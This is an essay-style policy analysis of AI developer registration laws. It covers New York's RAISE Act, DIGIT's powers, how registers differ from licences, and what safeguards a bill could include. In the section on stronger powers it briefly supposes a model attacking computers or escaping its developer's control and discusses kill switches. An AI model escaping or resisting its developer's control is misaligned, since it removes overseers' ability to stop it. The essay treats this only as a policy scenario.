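Better information could also help legislators write better rules. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the number of models above 10^27 operations at the end of 2027 runs from one to 20. A legislature considering a rule for those models would want a more precise number, and a register that recorded compute could count the registered ones. In New York, DIGIT must include any changes it recommends to the Act in its annual report to the governor and legislative leaders. It needs no new power to recommend changes, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

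McKernon and colleagues add that officials who notice a problem early may be able to settle it informally before it requires heavier regulation. A laboratory that wants good relations with its regulator will often answer an informal question. But the register is least useful when a developer refuses to cooperate, which is the case that worries critics most.

### Whether more powers would satisfy the critics

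Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by adding powers to demand information and to inspect. Neither power would let officials decide whether a developer may train or release a model, so the law would still require registration rather than a license. A short deadline for answers would have been particularly useful in July 2026, when another government body might have needed to know within hours whether any agents were still active.

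Inspection would cost more and raise the security concerns discussed earlier, because inspectors would see material that developers keep off the register. A bill could limit inspections to cases where a filing contradicts other evidence or a developer has reported an incident. It could also let inspectors read sensitive records at the company without taking copies.

Stronger powers achieve little if officials don't recognise the danger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten filings over a decade each describe a serious problem. An office that can suspend any model but recognises only two of the problems will stop two. If the office lacks that power but recognises eight, and gets half of those developers to fix the problem by questioning them, it will stop four. A legislature with a limited budget might therefore do better to hire engineers than to add the power to suspend models.

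The power to order changes to a model is harder to include in a registration bill. McKernon and colleagues think AI safety standards are too immature to make mandatory, and without a standard, developers can't know in advance what officials might order. A bill could let officials enforce each developer's own safety framework, as New York does with fines, but this gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

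Suspension would satisfy more of the critics who think registration is too weak, but it would alarm those who fear licensing. It would also cost a developer far more than any of New York's fines. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $137 million for each day a suspension stopped all its sales, which is 375 times what the daily penalty would total over a full year. An official with the power to suspend sales could get almost anything from the company by threatening to use it, including changes that no law requires.

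A narrower emergency power might let officials stop a model for 72 hours if they had evidence that it was attacking computers or escaping its developer's control. They would need a court's permission to keep it stopped for longer. Developers would not need approval to train or release a model, and officials could not use the power merely because they disliked a test result. This would not satisfy Sexton, who wants the government to vet models before release.

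New York may add something similar. Hochul has suggested a "kill switch" that could isolate or shut down an advanced model that was out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A requirement to build such a switch is a safety standard, and it could leave the developer free to decide when to use it. If officials could order its use, the state would have the power to suspend a model. A bill that requires a switch should therefore specify who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and who may order the model turned back on.

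## Whether registration leads to licensing

Some critics object even to a simple register because they expect licensing to follow it. They most fear the power to stop a model, which other critics find missing from registration laws.

This objection often combines two claims. The first is that some registration laws already require permission in effect, which a reader can check in the text of a bill. The second is that a register that only records filings makes a later licensing law more likely. This second claim predicts what legislators and officials will do, so the text of a bill can only make it more or less plausible.

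### When a register is already a licence

A register works as a licence if the law makes an activity unlawful without a current entry and lets an official refuse or cancel that entry. Neither feature is enough alone. If officials must accept every complete form, any developer can get an entry by filling one in. And if everyone may keep using a model after officials remove it from the register, the developer suffers only bad publicity.

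How much control registration gives officials depends on their grounds for refusing it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an American company must register its securities before most sales to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission can stop a registration that is misleading or incomplete, but not one that honestly describes a bad investment, so the scheme remains a form of registration with a check on the filing. The Environmental Protection Agency can refuse to register a pesticide because of the harm it would do, even if the manufacturer's application is complete and truthful, which makes the pesticide scheme a form of licensing.

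Delaying a registration can have the same effect as refusing it. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $5 million a day, but the developer may not release it until the agency acknowledges the registration. If the agency takes 90 days, the developer loses $450 million in sales. A bill can avoid this by making registration take effect when the agency receives the form.

The table applies the test to the main proposals and to the two older schemes.

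| Scheme | Is the activity unlawful without an entry? | Can officials refuse or cancel an entry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | Yes, for most public sales | Yes, if the filing is misleading or incomplete | Registration with a check on the filing |
| Pesticides | Yes, for most sales | Yes, because of the product's risks | Licensing |
| Carnegie proposal (2023) | Yes, for deployment and use | They can cancel it for an inadequate or deceptive filing | Depends on the meaning of "inadequate" |
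| McKernon and colleagues (2024) | Yes, for use by third parties | Not specified, though the authors reject licensing | Registration, if officials must accept complete entries |
| Hadfield (2026) | Yes, for commercial use | They can suspend it because of a dangerous capability | Close to licensing once a model is on the market |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | No express power | Registration |

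The Carnegie proposal, by Hadfield and colleagues, is the hardest to classify because it would deregister developers whose disclosures were "inadequate or deceptive". A court can decide whether a disclosure was deceptive by comparing it with the facts, but whether it was adequate depends on how much detail the official wanted. An official who disliked a model could keep calling the description of its training data too thin, and because the filing would be confidential, outsiders could not tell whether the complaint was fair. Officials would have much less room to do this if the bill defined an adequate filing as one that answers every question on a published list.

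The commentary's examples show how easily registration and licensing overlap. It gives broker-dealers, who trade securities for themselves and for clients, as an example of people who register with the government, and several paragraphs later gives brokers as an example of people who need a licence. It also cites the registration of companies that handle nuclear materials, but according to McKernon and colleagues, the nuclear register records whether each product requires a specific licence, comes under a general one or is exempt. A critic could fairly reply that this precedent comes from an industry where the government also controls who may operate.

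New York's Act has the first feature of a licence but not the second. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate's amending bill that contains the final text, gives DIGIT no power to refuse or cancel a developer's statement, although DIGIT could perhaps treat an incomplete one as unfiled.

The payment requirement could still give officials more influence than the drafters may have intended. A developer must file and also pay its share of the office's costs, so one that disputes its bill and withholds payment may be operating unlawfully. A rule allowing developers to pay under protest and reclaim the money later would solve this.

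The other is the requirement to supply whatever information DIGIT asks for. If DIGIT asked for test results, a developer could comply even if the results were bad. If it asked for an outside auditor's certificate that the model is safe, the developer could not file until an auditor agreed to sign, and the auditor would in effect be issuing a licence. A court might well decide that such a certificate is not "information" under the Act, but a bill could exclude such certificates explicitly in one sentence.

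### What the advocates say about later licensing

Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that a register could lead to licensing. They call it "an important foundational step" where the public and policymakers want licences, and suggest models that help manage the power grid as a possible case. They also think disclosure and auditing may turn out to be enough. They argue that nobody yet knows which rules the technology needs, and that a government should find out before it chooses.

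McKernon and colleagues write that their registry is not intended as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they also list policies that a registry could enable, among them:

- licensing based on a model's capabilities, uses or training compute
- limits on who may use the most powerful models
- compulsory off-switches
- government audits of particular laboratories
- compulsory impact assessments

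They add that, in extreme cases, a government might order a pause in the development of certain models and would need the registry to find them. They also say the registry is meant mainly to support future regulation, not to stand alone.

The denial and the list are consistent, because the denial concerns only excessive regulation and the list contains things a government might reasonably want. But the denial would not reassure someone who thinks any licensing of AI models is excessive. McKernon and colleagues leave licensing out because AI safety standards are immature, and that reason would disappear if the standards improved.

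Other advocates would combine registration and licensing from the start. Guha and colleagues found that several proposals paired registration with licensing, incident reporting or a new oversight body. They think registration is most useful when officials use the information to make decisions. That view is sensible, but it slightly undercuts any promise that registration will never lead to further regulation.

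### How a plain register could make licensing likelier

The most straightforward way registration could lead to licensing is by making it cheaper to introduce. Before a government can license developers, it has to define who counts as one, find them, build a system for their documents and hire people to read the documents. A government that runs a register has already done much of this. A New York legislator who later proposes licensing can point out that the state has already paid for a portal and knows which developers to send the forms to.

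However, a licensing authority's hardest job is deciding whether a model is safe, and a list of names and addresses doesn't help with that. In New York, the relevant expertise is more likely to come from the new research centre at Binghamton University. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute to the centre's work, using computing power from Empire AI, but that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. A critic who worries about licensing becoming easier should probably worry more about the centre than the register, although the centre might also find that the models are safer than people feared.

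A register also creates an agency whose staff may come to want more powers, whether from ambition or because they see problems they cannot fix. Hochul called DIGIT a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance" (quoted in National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026) and planned for it to coordinate policy on social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing as well as frontier models. DIGIT can recommend more powers for itself in its annual report. Large developers pay its running costs, so legislators can expand it without finding much of the money in the state budget, which removes one of the usual limits on an agency's growth.

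The agency may gain allies among the companies it regulates. A large laboratory that already has a compliance department might welcome a licence that its smaller competitors would struggle to obtain. Spangler reports that executives of several major AI companies called for an industrywide slowdown in September 2026. They may have been sincere about the danger, but licensing would be easier to pass if such companies supported it.

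The last mechanism is a change in what people regard as normal. Requiring government permission to train a model is a large step for a state that requires nothing, but it may look like a technical amendment once developers must file statements, submit test results and have auditors check them. If a state adds these requirements one at a time, each change is small, and legislators may never vote on whether they want the whole sequence.

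New York City's register of the algorithms its own agencies use is a mild example of registration requirements growing. The mayor created the register by executive order in 2019, and McKernon and colleagues report that its entries first covered basic facts such as each tool's name and purpose. A later plan added details of the training data, the type of model and whether it stored identifying information. Nothing in their account suggests that the register became a means of approving tools.

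These mechanisms matter only to the extent that they change the probability of licensing, because a licensing law that would have passed anyway is not a cost of registration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad licensing law would cost the country $10 billion, and that a register raises its probability from 20% to 22%. The expected cost is $200 million. Under the Commerce Department's estimate, ten years of paperwork would cost the industry only $10 million, so a critic who believes in even a small effect on licensing is right to treat it as the larger issue. But if legislators concluded from the filings that licensing was unnecessary, and the probability fell to 17%, the register would save an expected $300 million. The argument depends almost entirely on whether the register raises or lowers the probability, which nobody has measured.

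### What New York plans to add

Events in New York give critics some reason for concern. WRFA reported in September 2026 that Hochul would spend the coming months exploring ways to build on the RAISE Act, which had not yet taken effect. According to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*, she said the law could be stronger and that the state could act in the next legislative session. When a reporter asked whether she regretted the amendments that had weakened the law, she did not answer directly.

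Hochul's remarks on a kill switch were more tentative than some coverage might suggest. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) presents it as something the state may need, and Spangler reports only that the state could investigate such safeguards. Hochul did not propose in any of these accounts that developers get approval before they train or release a model. A White House official who criticized state laws in an email to Spangler complained about a "patchwork" and about the most restrictive states setting national policy, which are different concerns from licensing.

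The Act's two sponsors have more definite plans. World Journal reports that State Senator Andrew Gounardes has introduced two bills, which were still in committee in September. One would require large developers to have an independent review every year, and the other would have the state set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. Assembly member Alex Bores wants companies to supply more data and the state to consider wider monitoring and safety testing.

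None of these is a licence by itself. A developer that failed its yearly review could keep operating unless the law made passing a condition of operating. A developer that fell below a minimum standard might face a fine, but it wouldn't have needed permission beforehand.

Together, though, they could amount to a licence, even if the law never used the word. Suppose the state sets minimum standards, an auditor must certify each year that the developer meets them, and a one-line amendment adds the certificate to the documents a developer must include in its disclosure statement. Because the Act already makes it unlawful to operate without a current statement, a developer whose auditor refused to certify it would have to stop operating. Anyone reading an amendment to a registration law should therefore check whether it adds a document that someone other than the developer can withhold.

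The state's one completed revision of the Act loosened it, cutting the penalties and dropping a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Some evidence also suggests that demands for stronger powers do not depend on registers. World Journal notes that New York's law, unlike California's, requires large developers to register. Yet California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already proposed kill switches, and Edwards describes Hochul as following California's lead. In July 2026, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed a federal law that would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems. They did so even though the Biden administration's plan for regular federal reporting had never taken effect.

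Public alarm seems to have been the stronger influence. A reporter interviewed by Willard (2026) in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* recalled that in May Hochul was not talking about a full moratorium on data centres. By July she had ordered a moratorium of up to a year, and she then promoted it in her re-election campaign. In November she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots. She had also vetoed another bill to regulate AI, so she does not accept every restriction legislators send her. The RAISE Act's register covers neither toys nor data centres, and the state needed no register of developers to restrict either.

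### Registers that gained powers and registers that did not

The history of pesticide law is good evidence for the critics. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947, a manufacturer could insist on registration "under protest" when officials objected to its product. Congress removed that right 17 years later, in 1964, which gave officials an effective power to refuse registration. In 1972 Congress also required them to consider a pesticide's effects on the environment when deciding whether to register it. By then many Americans were worried about pesticides, partly because of Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, so Congress might have acted without the register. But with the register in place, Congress could give new powers to the officials who were already receiving applications instead of creating a new system.

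China's register of algorithms grew faster. McKernon and colleagues report that China announced it in 2021 and extended it in 2022 and 2023. Providers of certain algorithms, including some that generate content, must file basic information and an assessment of their own product within ten days of publication. A duty to file after publication is formally registration, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to make sure officials are content before publishing.

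China's case is better evidence that a register's scope can widen quickly than that a register causes licensing. McKernon and colleagues describe the Chinese register's main purpose as managing generative AI's effect on public opinion and preventing social disruption. A government with that aim would probably seek control over chatbots even without a register. The risks are somewhat different for a legislature in a country where courts can strike down an agency's demands.

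Other registers have existed for decades without turning into licensing schemes. The Securities Act has required registration since 1933, and federal officials still don't judge whether an investment is a good one. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who act for foreign governments and certain other foreign interests to register with the Department of Justice. Guha and colleagues note that these agents must update their filings every six months and give the department copies of the material they distribute, and that a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. It is illegal to do this work without registering, but the department does not choose which agents may work or whom they may represent.

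As Guha and colleagues explain, American medical device manufacturers must register with the Food and Drug Administration and list the devices they sell. Further requirements depend on risk. The lowest-risk devices, such as bandages, face only general controls after they go on sale, whereas riskier ones, such as pacemakers, may need approval and a factory inspection beforehand. If AI regulation developed like this, most registered models might never need a licence, though the most capable ones might.

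A register can disappear too, as the Commerce Department's planned reporting duty for AI developers did before it took effect.

These examples cannot show how often registration leads to licensing, because people remember the registers that became powerful or controversial and forget the thousands that became neither. They do suggest that the change is more likely when officials have an objective test to apply. Officials can measure whether a pesticide poisons fish, so Congress could give them a standard. No comparable test exists for whether an investment is worth buying, and a free country should keep opinions about a foreign agent's message out of a registration decision.

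Assessing an AI model falls somewhere between testing a product for poison and judging an investment. Officials cannot yet measure most of the risks reliably, which is why McKernon and colleagues oppose licensing for now. But testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is more like testing for poison. If such tests become reliable, pressure to use them before release will grow whether or not a register exists.

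### Whether a separate law is protection enough

Supporters of registration point out that licensing would need its own law, which opponents could fight when somebody proposed it. This is mostly true in New York, where DIGIT could not make developers wait for approval unless the legislature passed a bill and the governor signed it. The Trump administration might then challenge that law, as it plans to do with other state AI laws.

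The reply is weaker when a register rests on an executive decision. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that existing American laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow a start on registration without new legislation. A president who can create a register this way can also change it, within the limits of those laws. This makes the register easier to expand or abolish, and in either case critics should want the legislature to define the powers in law.

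The need for a new law also does little to answer the argument that registration makes licensing seem normal. Critics accept that legislators would have to vote for licensing, but worry that the register makes them more likely to do so. To answer them, an advocate needs to give a reason to expect the later vote to be better informed.

### Whether information could make licensing less likely

Registration could produce information that weakens the case for licensing. McKernon and colleagues want governments to adopt stronger rules only if evidence shows a clear need for them. A legislator who sees five years of test results with nothing alarming in them might lose interest in licensing, or limit it to the few models with a particular dangerous skill.

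Guha and colleagues describe a case in which people feared a new technology more than the evidence justified. In 2010, researchers announced a breakthrough in synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. Congress held a hearing, and some people called for urgent restrictions because they expected amateurs to make dangerous viruses. The worst predictions did not come true. A study by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most amateurs were still learning the basics and that their culture of openness made it very unlikely that anyone with bad intentions would infiltrate them. A government that had this information early on would have had less reason to overreact. But researchers obtained it without a national register of amateur biologists.

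An AI register can do the same only if it contains evidence about risk. New York's register entries could not reassure anyone, because a list of owners and offices doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. The quarterly risk summaries are more relevant, but they are confidential, so sceptical voters would have to trust officials' account of them. People also tend to react more strongly to one disaster than to a hundred uneventful reports, so reassuring evidence may have less political effect than it should.

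The information could equally show that licensing is needed. Critics who oppose licensing because they expect it to do more harm than good should then change their minds, since a register that leads to a justified rule has worked well. Critics who distrust any government with the power to license models will not be persuaded, and the safeguards in the bill matter more to them than the quality of the evidence.

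### Safeguards a bill can include

A bill can bar officials from refusing an entry. It might provide that "a complete statement takes effect when the office receives it", and that the office may not refuse, suspend or cancel an entry because of a model's design, capabilities or risks. This is strong protection against officials, because a developer could ask a court to enforce it, but a later legislature could repeal it like any ordinary law. Legislators would have to delete these provisions in public, though, and opponents could cite the deletion as proof of the new bill's purpose.

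A closed list of questions guards better against gradual expansion. The agency could reword a question but not add one without a new law, and the bill could bar it from requiring any document that depends on the approval of an auditor or other outsider. But the form will go out of date, as a compute threshold does. A sensible compromise is to let the agency add factual questions, with a cap on the total hours needed to complete the form, while allowing no exceptions to the ban on requiring outside approval.

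Limits on how officials may use the data are harder to enforce. A bill could let them use filings to contact developers, respond to incidents and publish statistics, but not to decide who may operate. New York's Act has no such limit, and it lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. A strict limit would reassure one group of critics, but it would confirm another group's objection by keeping useful warnings from people who could act on them. It would also do little to prevent licensing, because a legislature can lift the limit and officials could remember the names of 15 companies without the filings. Deleting old technical details is more reliable, since a later law cannot bring them back.

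An expiry date is the best protection against a register being kept out of habit, because it requires supporters to assemble a majority to renew the register instead of leaving opponents to assemble one to abolish it. New York's Act has no expiry date. If the legislature had set one at the end of 2031, it could have read four of DIGIT's annual reports, which start in January 2028, before deciding whether to renew the register, compared with only one if it had chosen the end of 2028.

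Expiry gives legislators a regular occasion to strengthen the law, a drawback that critics of licensing may overlook. Supporters of stronger powers can attach them to a renewal bill that many members feel obliged to pass. If the deadline falls a month after a serious accident, legislators may well add a power to refuse registration. A registration bill can reduce this risk by letting the register continue unchanged for a single extra year if legislators do not agree on a replacement in time.
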